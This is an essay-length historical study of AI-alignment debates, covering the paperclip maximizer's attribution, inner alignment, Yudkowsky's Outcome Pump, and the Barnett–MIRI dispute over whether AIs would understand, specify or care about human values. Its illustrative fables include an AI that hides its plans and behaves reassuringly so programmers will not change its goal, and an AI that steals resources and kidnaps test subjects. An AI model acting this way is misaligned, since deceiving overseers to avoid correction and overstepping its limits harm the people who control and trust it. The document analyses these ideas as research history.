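The entry's attribution became less accurate. Yudkowsky had said the idea might be Bostrom's, but the entry leaves out that possibility. It also now implies that he first mentioned a "squiggle maximizer" on the Extropians list, when his message of March 2003 was about paperclips. Further down, the entry still describes the machine improving itself to increase "the number of paperclips". It also keeps Bostrom's phrase about transforming "first all of earth", though its main text no longer names him.

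Some LessWrong users objected to the new title, arguing that the popular paperclip story and the squiggle maximizer are different ideas despite their shared origin. The popular story, in which an AI follows a foolish order, may be a poor forecast, but it clearly shows newcomers why the wording of a goal matters. By renaming the entry, editors had also filed years of old posts about paperclips under a word their authors never used. Of the 42 posts LessWrong lists under the entry, more than half have some form of "paperclip" in the title, and none has "squiggle".

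The renaming is also defensible, because a new name can stop a misunderstanding from spreading when most readers misunderstand the old one. The entry keeps the old name in its title and explains the change in a historical note. But the note presents the popular story only as a mistaken reading of the squiggle maximizer, so the older text is a better guide to what people meant by "paperclip maximizer" in 2010 or 2015.

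People credited Yudkowsky with the scenario before these edits. A LessWrong post from July 2011 had "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario" in its title. People now state the credit more firmly. A later post, *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, calls Yudkowsky the "original creator" and says he regrets "his original formulation". In 2018 he wasn't certain that he was the creator, and he blamed the retelling.

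### What a text from 2003 can show

The historical note relies on the term "inner alignment", which nobody was using in 2003. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a training process that searches for a neural network that scores well on some objective. That network may itself search for plans that serve an objective, which may differ from the first. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match.

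The historian Quentin Skinner warned against reading later doctrines into earlier authors in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969). One of his examples was Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who had remarked on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Historians had argued over whether Marsilius believed in the separation of powers, a doctrine that by Skinner's account emerged about two centuries after his death. Skinner proposed ruling out any reading that the writer could never have accepted as a correct description of what he meant.

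This case is harder than Skinner's, because the author is alive and accepts the description. Skinner gave authors special authority over their own intentions, though he allowed that an observer might sometimes explain their behaviour better than they could. But Yudkowsky accepted the description 15 years or more after he wrote the message, and the question is what he meant at the time. The absence of the term doesn't settle the question either, since people can describe a problem before anyone names it. To describe this problem, a text from 2003 would need to include the goal the builders intended, the different goal the AI ended up with, and a failure in between that wasn't just a bad choice of goal. The March message includes only the second.

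Another message from the same spring gives Yudkowsky much better support. On 10 May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that governments and corporations would give AIs values that served their own interests. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this assumed they could give an AI values at all. He wrote that anyone able to give an AI "any set of values" could also give it fair ones. He thought the hard part was building an AI that reliably took on any values. Those who tried without understanding how would in effect be killing themselves, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He also rejected the assumption that anyone can make an AI do anything.

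That is very close to what he told Harris 15 years later. He gave Harris his account more than a year before the 2019 paper, so he can't have taken it from that paper. The setting he remembered also fits the March message, where he was answering someone who apparently saw something to admire in hostile machines. By 2006 he was also raising a difficulty with learned goals. In an argument about a draft paper, Hibbard (2006, *Re: Two draft papers*) quotes him as calling it a problem "general to supervised learning and reinforcement", the two methods Hibbard wanted to use. His 2008 chapter on AI risk included an AI that tiles the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, so by then he was certainly thinking of tiny shapes as the end product of a goal gone wrong.

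However, the May message doesn't mention paperclips, and part of it supports the opposite reading. Yudkowsky also wrote that "the scary part is someone getting the definitions *wrong*", so that the AI didn't do what they had expected. A wrong definition is usually an outer alignment failure. He seems to have worried about both kinds of mistake without separating them, as people did before the two had names.

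Yudkowsky's next known text about paperclips is an SL4 post from 15 February 2004. Another member, Keith Henson, had suggested that a paperclip-making AI might reconsider what paperclips are for and switch to plastic ones, or to report covers. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked why that would matter to "a mind that only wants paperclips". He added that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". The remark is partly a joke, but the machine in it would be built to make paperclips, and ordinary ones. Earlier in the exchange, he had guessed that Henson was picturing a neural network trained by reinforcement, which doesn't cleanly separate its goal from its knowledge of the world. Yudkowsky's own paperclip maker did separate them, so it is a poor match for the learned networks of the 2019 paper.

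The documents show that Yudkowsky used the paperclip example in March 2003, and that by May he thought it very hard to give an AI any chosen goal. No known text from those years connects the two. His memory may well be right, since he held the view he describes within two months of the message, and mailing-list archives may be missing posts. But the wiki originally stated the inner alignment lesson as fact, which went further than the available evidence supports.

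The popular version also probably isn't a distortion of anything Yudkowsky wrote. In 2003 Bostrom published an example of a paperclip maximizer that results from a programmers' mistake, and for years LessWrong's own wiki sent readers to that paper. Someone who learned the example there and later retold it as a story about a badly worded order would have been misremembering Bostrom. If the message Yudkowsky is looking for turns up with a date before March 2003, it would be strong evidence that he had the idea first and meant what he says he meant. But readers could still have got the popular story from the second of Bostrom's two passages.

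## Did MIRI say that machines would not understand human values?

Yudkowsky did write a story about a badly worded wish, though he may never have written one about a badly worded order for paperclips. People began arguing over what the story meant after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ordinary moral questions and usually did what people meant by their instructions. Some readers remembered MIRI warning for years that it would be hard to get human values into a machine, and asked why its researchers hadn't become more hopeful. The researchers answered that these readers had misunderstood the warnings.

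### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked readers to imagine that they use a wheelchair, that their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and that they own an Outcome Pump. This device contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs, so the owner only experiences the history in which it does.

The owner can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own probability of a reset. For a fair coin, if heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

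The pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English. The owner uses a photograph to identify their mother, then sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The setting favours only distance, so a freak accident can become more likely than a rescue. Suppose a rescue was originally a thousand times more likely than an explosion. A history with a rescue has a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding a reset. An explosion throws her much further, so a history with one has a one-in-a-hundred chance. With resets, the explosion is ten times more likely than the rescue.

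The owner could rule out explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Every rule leaves out something else the owner cares about, such as the mother's health, her state of mind or the family dog. Yudkowsky wrote that a person's judgements have a finite but not necessarily small Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could reproduce them. He concluded that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality", and that the only safe genie would be one that already judged outcomes as its owner does.

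### Understanding, specifying and caring

The dispute involves three claims that are easy to merge:

- The understanding claim is that an AI would not know what people value.
- The specification claim is that it is hard to write down, or extract from people, a function that ranks outcomes roughly as they would.
- The motivation claim is that it is hard to make an AI care about those values, even if it knows what they are.

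An AI could know that a patient wants to live, and say so when asked, while pursuing a goal that takes no account of the patient. The claim about motivation would then be true even though the claim about understanding would be false.

The Outcome Pump can't misunderstand anything, so the story is no evidence for the understanding claim. The pump does exactly what its owner sets it to do, but the setting is wrong, so the story mainly illustrates the specification claim. Yudkowsky came closer to the motivation claim at the end, where he wrote that a safe genie must share its owner's values.

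### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong. Barnett (2023) agreed that MIRI had never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values, and that its researchers had generally expected further difficulty in making AIs care about them. But he remembered the researchers saying that specifying those values would be hard too, and he thought GPT-4 was evidence that it was easier than they had believed.

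Barnett distinguished understanding human values from specifying them by whether people can use the result. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. A specification is a function that people can use to get the value of an outcome. In principle, they could also give it to a machine that maximises whatever function it receives. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor of GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad, and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about the answers.

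His evidence came mostly from texts by Soares and Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger, who had worked with both of them at MIRI for about ten years, went through it in the comments.

### The exhibits and Bensinger's replies

Barnett took his definition of "value identification" from Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many entries. Its entry describes the problem as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from other outcomes. Bensinger replied that the entry was a three-sentence stub, and that he couldn't tell whether it meant pinpointing outcomes in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. A search of MIRI's website for the term had found nothing.

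MIRI's own phrase was "value specification", and Bensinger suspected that its use of the phrase had been "needlessly confusing". He recalled that MIRI had reluctantly settled on it in 2014 as a name for the part of alignment that would remain once someone could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. Diamonds are easy to define, so what remains is mostly the problem of specifying a goal that is harder to define. He wrote that MIRI considered this part "smallish but nontrivial". That is consistent with Barnett's claim that MIRI thought specification was hard, but not with the idea that MIRI thought it was the main difficulty.

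Barnett also quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger pointed to the next sentences, which return to a problem from earlier in the paper. In that problem, an AI meant to make diamonds represents the world as atoms, and its programmers build a tool to find the carbon atoms in that representation. If the AI later switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon, and the AI could become indifferent to nearly everything. Soares thought the same could happen to the part of an AI's model that represents a person's preferences. On Bensinger's reading, extracting preferences meant finding that part and connecting it to the AI's goals in a way that still works after such changes, which is much harder than asking a chatbot for moral advice.

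Soares and Bensinger also both cited the paper's abstract, which states that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". That is hard to reconcile with the understanding claim. But *The Value Learning Problem* has more than one abstract. In an early version, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". This is very close to the specification claim, so two careful readers could disagree about the paper's main point.

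Yudkowsky's 2016 talk included a fable about why alignment is hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it can only do so by making people happy. After an upgrade, it asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then works out how to make people's brains produce their own opiates. It can now predict that the programmers would object and change its goal, so it behaves reassuringly. Barnett read this as a story about a badly specified goal. Bensinger replied that the AI speaks English and knows what the programmers want. The two readings are compatible, because the programmers choose the wrong goal and the AI's understanding doesn't correct it. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky used smiles because the flaw is easy to see, and that far more complex goals also tend to fail when a powerful AI optimises them hard enough.

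In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene a "pretty realistic" fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the maximising part of the system to the result of that process. Barnett took this to mean that MIRI worried about both steps.

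According to Bensinger, the broom goes wrong because even a small task is hard to express as a ranking of outcomes that a machine can maximise without serious harm, not because it misunderstands the word "fill". But this is a form of the specification claim, so his reply rules out the understanding claim and leaves most of Barnett's reading intact. Bensinger accepted that the example might not be very useful, since it had caused this confusion.

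Both men also quoted MIRI's technical agenda, which describes an AI that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Bensinger's quotation ends with the point that people must build a system to pursue the intended goals, because it isn't enough for the system to work them out. Barnett's continues into the next paragraph, which calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". The agenda then suggests a possible way forward, which is to build agents that learn values from data, as programs learn to recognise cats. It therefore makes both the motivation claim and a strong claim about the difficulty of specifying values by hand. GPT-4 learned from data, so its success doesn't contradict the second claim.

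People defending MIRI most often quote the title of Bensinger's September 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett argued that many of them had misread it. The AI in the essay cares intensely about the utility function its programmers wrote, and is indifferent only to what they meant by it. Bensinger agreed. He said that at the time he would have endorsed the broader point that an AI could understand people's values without sharing them, but he didn't think the essay made it explicitly. He also thought some of the essay's other points were false or confusingly written. He had published it soon after he started learning about the subject, before he worked at MIRI.

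Bensinger had said that MIRI never considered an explicit value function an important part of alignment. Barnett's best evidence that specification did matter to MIRI was another Arbital entry, on "the problem of fully updated deference", which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. It describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what we truly value. According to the entry, having this function "probably solves the whole problem", since a superintelligence could supply most of the description. This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's recollection. However, GPT-4 answers questions about situations that people describe in words, which is much less than finding everything of value in a physical description of the universe.

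### Yudkowsky and Soares reply

Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Smoother bearings might be part of such a machine, but they shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful of building it.

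On this account, the complexity of values matters because it makes them hard to instil. Suppose a description of human values takes *N* bits. There are 2ᴺ strings of that length, so one chosen at random has a one in 2ᴺ chance of being right. That is about one in a million for 20 bits, and human values would surely take far more. A commenter in a later discussion noted that this argument barely depends on how complex human values are, because a random choice would also be very unlikely to match much simpler ones.

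Another commenter summed up Barnett's answer as a short program that asks GPT what is good, so that the AI's builders no longer have to put all the complexity in themselves. Barnett called the summary "reasonably accurate". Someone replied that a program could just as easily phone a random stranger and ask the same question, and nobody would count that as progress on alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be too slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas engineers could build a language model into the system and have it check every decision.

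Soares said he could only "half-see" Barnett's argument. He thought the hard part of value specification was singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that an AI wouldn't do this just by answering ethical dilemmas as well as a human does. He estimated that choosing a good target was less than 20% of the alignment problem. Barnett had given MIRI's figure as about 1% in the deliberately rough caricature at the start of his post.

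Soares also said that he generally started with how fragile human values are when he wanted to show people that choosing a goal was a problem at all, because most audiences needed that step first. This may be why so many people remember the specification claim as MIRI's main argument, since they heard it first and some may not have heard much more.

### The 2024 preface

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding human values. He pointed out that the essay's example isn't literally about an AI. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters to a larger argument about what an AI would need to want.

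The preface is right about the understanding claim, as the story of the mindless pump shows, but it doesn't mention the specification claim. That October, Barnett replied that he had never attributed the understanding claim to MIRI and couldn't tell whether the preface referred to him. He still thought the essay portrayed what people now call an outer alignment problem.

Yudkowsky called that description anachronistic because someone else invented the distinction between outer and inner alignment years after he wrote the essay. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the LessWrong wiki's statement that the paperclip maximizer was originally about inner alignment. By his own account, the essay illustrates that trying to say what you want by "putting crisp physical predicates on reality" won't work, which is the specification claim limited to rules that people write by hand.

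In the preface to his essay, Yudkowsky denied that the example was literally about an AI and explained how it bears on superintelligence. A reader who reviewed Barnett's post about a year after it appeared overstated this denial, writing that the preface "implausibly" denied that the essay was a parable about AI.

### How readers misread Barnett

Barnett's original post denied that MIRI had said machines would not understand human values, and complained that other critics used this claim as a straw man of MIRI's position. Yudkowsky nevertheless warned him against trying to show by "clever textual close reading" that MIRI had believed it. Bensinger and Soares also argued, in part of their replies, that MIRI had not believed it. Soares apologised when Barnett pointed out that he had already rejected the claim. Barnett suspected that Yudkowsky was answering a "stock character", a composite of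 people who had made cruder arguments to him before.

Barnett's post now opens with a correction. In it, he says that if readers remember only one thing, it should not be that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. About a year later, he wrote that he had been careless with his language and agreed with a reader, Seth Herd, that the post was "important but not well executed".

Barnett's post has changed since the MIRI researchers replied to it, which matters when judging who misread whom. Barnett said that he later added one clarifying paragraph, though he thought the version they read already made the same point. Passages quoted at the time also differ from the current text. Bensinger complained that Barnett had presented a remark from the start of Soares's 2017 talk as if it explained a diagram shown later. The post now introduces the remark separately.

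The definition of the problem has changed too. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Barnett quoted his own post as describing a function that reflects human values "with high fidelity". The current version adds that the function must be one "that can be optimized safely", which is a much higher standard. A model can agree with most people about most situations and still make rare errors that score very well, and a powerful optimiser would seek those out. GPT-4's good sense in everyday situations is reasonable evidence that a machine can meet the first standard, but weaker evidence about the second, which is closer to what Soares said he had meant all along.

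### What readers thought before GPT-4

Readers may have adjusted their memories after GPT-4 appeared, so older discussions are a useful check. In one LessWrong thread from well before its release, a writer discussed the "misspecified goal argument", the idea that a very capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would work against people. Asked whose argument it was, the writer wasn't sure and had found no good citation. The writer would assume by default that a new acquaintance who shared MIRI's outlook but worked elsewhere would give this argument as their main reason for concern, but couldn't guess whether someone from MIRI would. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the institute's own argument already differed from the version its followers repeated.

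In another thread, from around 2022, people argued over Yudkowsky's criticism of Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training a machine to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. One participant said he had spent a decade explaining, almost every two weeks, that an AI would know what people cared about but wouldn't care itself. That shows people were making the motivation claim long before GPT-4. The participant cited Bensinger's genie essay as the work of someone at MIRI, but by Bensinger's account he wrote it before joining.

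His opponent in the thread replied that "learning human values" can mean two things. Everyone in the argument accepted that a superintelligence might learn them while studying the world. Hibbard wanted a simpler system to learn them first, so that its builders could use the result as the AI's goal. Yudkowsky had predicted that this system would learn something superficial, such as smiling faces.

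A third participant quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Magical Categories", in which he wrote that novices think the difficulty is forcing an AI to obey, when "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data available during the AI's "childhood" could fully define. The participant who had been defending MIRI agreed that this was a better quotation for the other side and acknowledged that Yudkowsky's emphasis might have shifted between 2008 and 2013.

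### What the texts support

Critics who say MIRI predicted that a superintelligence wouldn't understand human values misrepresent its position. Nobody in these discussions produced a text in which Yudkowsky or Soares said this, and the opposite claim appears in several texts. In the comments under "Magical Categories", Yudkowsky wrote that a highly intelligent unfriendly AI's models of human moral reasoning would be "highly empirically accurate".

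A narrower claim has better support, that AIs would not understand human values early enough for people to use that understanding. The remark about an AI's childhood and Yudkowsky's criticism of Hibbard both fit this claim. In 2010, Yudkowsky also praised another commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". That line was about how quickly powerful AI would follow language ability, not about alignment, so it supports the narrower claim only indirectly. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Their expectations about which kind of AI would succeed are a separate matter, but they were wrong about timing, and Barnett was right to ask what followed from that error.

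Barnett was also right that MIRI presented specification as a real difficulty. Arbital's account of complexity of value says that making a nice AI is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". The texts don't make clear how much of the alignment problem this was, or whether specifying a value included getting it into the AI's goals. If it did, GPT-4's answers address only part of the specification problem, but if it didn't, they are good evidence that specification is easier than MIRI suggested, at least up to the level of ordinary human judgement. Yudkowsky's statement that MIRI was talking about preferences "in every instance" is too strong, because the record includes the sentence about communication.

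The motivation claim appears plainly in the technical agenda and in the later abstract of Soares's paper, so MIRI did not invent it in response to GPT-4. It is harder to establish whether MIRI's researchers always thought motivation was most of the problem. Soares has written that he had "long said" so, but that is his later account, and the older texts in the dispute don't weigh the two difficulties against each other.

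### From specification to motivation

Barnett's later arguments deal more directly with whether AIs care. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread on the EA Forum, he considered the possibility that GPT-4 only predicts human morality or lies about its motives. He found it more plausible that the model's good behaviour generalises in the ordinary way, as it would in a person. He added that this doesn't immediately imply that smarter-than-human AIs will be easy to align.

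In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training gives AIs strange motives that nobody chose. They say a chatbot's friendly words are weak evidence against this, because developers trained it to produce them. That November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that one could cast the same doubt on any good behaviour, such as a colleague bringing homemade cookies to the office. They also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating every new piece of evidence as compatible with their old theories. They wrote that "the result is the same" whether the pair were reinterpreting their past claims or the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything.

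A retroactive reinterpretation should leave old texts that conflict with the new account, while vague claims should leave texts that people can reasonably read in several ways. On whether a superintelligence would understand human values, the old texts and the later statements agree. On specification, vagueness is the better explanation, and Bensinger had admitted that the jargon was vague. In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues didn't repeat Barnett's 2023 acknowledgement that MIRI had generally treated getting an AI to care about human values as a further difficulty, so someone who read only that essay could easily think that MIRI had adopted this position after language models arrived.

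Other responses to the book also focus on motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares AIs with strange motives to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such AIs might be safe, but he still thinks depending on them is extremely dangerous once they are smarter than people.

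LessWrong posts from April and May 2026 still link to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The page now opens with Yudkowsky's 2024 explanation of the essay, followed by the story he wrote in 2007.

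## Did Yudkowsky expect symbolic AI to win? A memory checked against the archive

When Yudkowsky wrote *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2007, nobody knew which methods would lead to general AI. One candidate was symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules and the machine draws logical conclusions from them. A program for diagnosing illness, for example, might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis. People often call the older work in this style GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI".

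Another candidate was the neural network, which consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, took off around 2012 and led to today's language models.

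Some critics say MIRI worked out its case with hand-built AI in mind and kept the same conclusion after neural networks succeeded. Their criticism would be stronger if Yudkowsky had still favoured symbolic AI in 2016, when deep learning was already doing well. In 2025 a commenter on the EA Forum said that he had, based on their memory of a Facebook discussion.

### From a hedged memory to a stated fact

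The earliest known version is much more cautious. In *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, Bouchard (2023) asked LessWrong users when and why Yudkowsky's view had changed. Bouchard remembered reading a Facebook discussion in which Yudkowsky accepted the success of deep learning as evidence but still didn't think neural networks were "the royal road to AGI". Bouchard thought Yudkowsky had also leaned towards symbolic AI, "but I remember this less clearly".

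| Version | Source of the memory | Neural networks | Symbolic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard, November 2023 | Read a discussion between 2014 and 2017 | Not "the royal road" | Yudkowsky leaned towards it, with a warning about memory |
| A comment from 2025 | Had an exchange with Yudkowsky "in or around 2017" | Would not lead to AGI | Would lead to AGI instead |
| Comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal | A Facebook group, "around 2015 or 2016" | Less likely than symbolic AI to lead to AGI | More likely than deep learning |
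| Notices added in January 2026 | Exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, around 2016–2018 | "Important details" misremembered | Covered by the same warning |

The same person almost certainly wrote the 2023 question and the 2025 comments. Someone in the fundraising thread addressed the commenter as Yarrow, Bouchard's first name, and both accounts use the phrase "royal road to AGI" for a remark in a Facebook group.

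By 2025, the warning about memory had disappeared and the claim had become stronger. Suppose someone gives deep learning a 40% chance of leading to AGI, symbolic AI 5%, and some other method 55%. They could reasonably deny that deep learning is the royal road and still think it eight times as likely to work as symbolic AI. Another commenter pointed out that "not deep learning" covers a huge range of techniques, including evolutionary methods and programs that write other programs.

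A commenter in the fundraising thread replied that the claim about symbolic AI was "made up, as far as I can tell", and quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?", which says that GOFAI (symbolic) systems would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon". The essay is strong evidence of his view in 2008, but, as the commenter noted, it doesn't rule out a different opinion eight years later. Still, it would have been odd for Yudkowsky to become more favorable to symbolic AI just as neural networks were succeeding.

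The commenter at first stood by the claim, but then returned to the weaker wording about the royal road and admitted not knowing what kind of system Yudkowsky had preferred. Someone else asked whether the post could be found. On 18 January 2026 the commenter reported finding the old Facebook comments, and added notices to several EA Forum comments within half an hour. In the notices, the commenter tells readers to treat the recollections as "unreliable memory" and links to a separate comment about the content of the exchanges. In one case the commenter also struck out the mistaken sentences, leaving them legible.

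The correction was careful, honest and public, and it took some effort. It also shows that "made up" was too harsh, because the memory was based on real exchanges. The notices don't list the mistaken details, so they don't establish that Yudkowsky had said the opposite. Still, nobody should cite the earlier comments as evidence that he favoured symbolic AI. Given the mention of Bensinger, the memory may have combined remarks by two people, though the notices don't say so.

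### Memory for old opinions

Psychologists have tested how well people remember their own forecasts once they know what happened. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their original estimates and to say which events they believed had happened.

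In results published in 1975, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. They also remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they thought hadn't happened, though this effect was weaker. About two weeks after the first questionnaire, 67% of the students showed the overall pattern, and after several months 84% did. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was.

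Even a modest error of this kind can make a forecaster's record look much better. Suppose someone gave an event a 30% chance, it happened, and they now remember saying 50%. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the result, counting an event that happened as 1, so a lower score is better. The real forecast scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, while the remembered one scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, about half as much.

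People can misremember their opinions as well as their forecasts. In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing pupils to integrate schools, then put them in discussions with someone primed to argue the other side. Many changed their minds, and they tended to remember their original views as closer to their new ones than they had been.

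These experiments tested people's memories of their own views, so they can't explain Bouchard's mistake about someone else's. They are more directly relevant to what Yudkowsky says about his old views. They are also a reason for caution about his colleagues' accounts, since anyone who knows that neural networks succeeded may find it hard to recall how the question looked beforehand.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks

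Yudkowsky was plainly sceptical of neural networks in 2008. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", he complained that people kept presenting them as a revolutionary idea after thirty years of promotion. He wrote that they had been "failing" to produce real AI for all that time, but explained in brackets that he meant "not yet succeeding", and added that this alone didn't justify any particular conclusion. So part of his complaint was about marketing, but he also wrote in the comments, "I'm no fan of neurons", and said that other posts might make this clearer.

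In posts on reasoning by analogy, Yudkowsky argued that a network's resemblance to a brain was no reason to expect it to be intelligent. He wrote that a standard artificial network resembles real biology in the way a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He admired designs whose builders understood them. In a 2008 essay, he praised a robot controlled by a network of about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, because its makers knew how the network worked.

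Yudkowsky was therefore sceptical of both sides in the essay's title. One defender on the EA Forum described Yudkowsky's preferred approach as Bayesian and logical, meaning it drew on probability theory and formal reasoning. Preferring designs that are understood mathematically isn't the same as trusting large collections of hand-written rules, but it is easy to see how someone could later remember the approach as symbolic AI.

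People also use these terms loosely. In another thread, one commenter had used "GOFAI" to include the search methods in game-playing programs, and conceded that this might be the wrong word. Someone recalled that Yudkowsky was "pretty agnostic" about methods in 2008, except that he mostly or entirely ruled out systems like Cyc, a long-running project to encode common-sense knowledge by hand. Someone also replied "Nope" to part of one person's account. These competing recollections are weaker evidence than the essay, in which Yudkowsky rejects GOFAI in his own words.

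In his 2008 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky gave another reason for his scepticism. He wrote that users couldn't tell how neural networks reached their decisions, and that the networks' inventors hadn't been thinking about long-term safety. He wanted an AI that could improve itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal. His "nightmare scenario" was that the field would develop powerful techniques that could together produce an unsafe AI but couldn't be used to build a safe one. He counted neural networks among these techniques, and he had not ruled out that they might work.

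Yudkowsky's defenders and critics disagree about how much this passage excuses. One person replying to Bouchard's question argued that opacity was always Yudkowsky's main objection and that his mistake was about timing, which almost everyone interested in neural networks got wrong. In 2008, this person said, even an enthusiastic laboratory could boast of little more than winning a handwritten-digit contest. In a separate discussion, a critic said that the posts on analogy don't read like the work of someone who expected neural networks to succeed. A defender there agreed that the posts counted against Yudkowsky's sense of which research would work, but pointed out that the networks of 2007 still needed other advances.

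The two also disagreed about how to score Yudkowsky. One system scores people who make no prediction lower than those who predict correctly, while the other penalizes only wrong predictions. He does badly under the first because he didn't foresee the rise of neural networks. His score under the second depends on whether "no fan of neurons" was a forecast or just a low opinion of the research.

The evidence that Yudkowsky changed his mind is better than the evidence of exactly when he did. In a discussion with AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said he still wasn't convinced that a vastly larger version of the GPT design would match human performance. In a 2023 interview with podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had told people that "stacking more layers of transformers" (the kind of network behind GPT) wouldn't lead all the way to AGI. GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, and he agreed that his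 intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk that year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity might need "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

This partly answers Bouchard's question and contradicts the later complaint that Yudkowsky had never discussed the change, but it doesn't fully explain how his views changed between 2008 and 2023. One person who replied to Bouchard guessed that the turning point was AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The guess was based on a second-hand memory that someone who worked at MIRI had once said AlphaGo surprised Yudkowsky.

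### Did MIRI's case change with the technology?

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk Magazine, Clara Collier wrote that in 2008 Yudkowsky, like mainstream researchers, had seen little potential in deep learning, and gave him credit for admitting the mistake. The models in his old posts were "hand-coded", whereas the new book is about neural networks that learn from data. Yet in Collier's view "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". Collier added that training on human writing might give AIs human values and ways of thinking, which would weaken the case for doom.

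The commenter in the fundraising thread quoted this passage while claiming that Yudkowsky had switched from symbolic AI. But the passage doesn't mention symbolic AI, and "hand-coded" is a broader term. Collier's objection doesn't depend on the Facebook memory, so the January correction doesn't weaken it.

A commenter who identified as a MIRI employee, but said they did not speak for Yudkowsky, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been crucial. The commenter said Yudkowsky had sometimes guessed wrong about methods, but his argument was that any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe. They compared this to knowing that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. On this view, deep learning makes safety even harder, because engineers understand a system they have trained less well than one they have designed.

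The 2008 chapter supports part of this reply. Yudkowsky already thought that opaque methods were dangerous, so he can consistently remain worried now that they have succeeded. But the chapter also shows that methods mattered a great deal to his ideas about a solution, since he thought a safe AI would need a very different design. The dispute about methods can therefore affect what researchers should do about the danger of AI, even if it doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

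The reply also doesn't answer Collier's point about human writing, which is about what the systems learn from. An opaque system can still absorb human values. The employee said the book's online supplement answers the point at length. The commenter objected that a general argument about every possible AI wouldn't persuade anyone without specific assumptions about how the technology works. This is the stronger form of the critics' complaint. Finding out what Yudkowsky once expected can't settle it, just as it can't settle the dispute over whether machines would understand human values.

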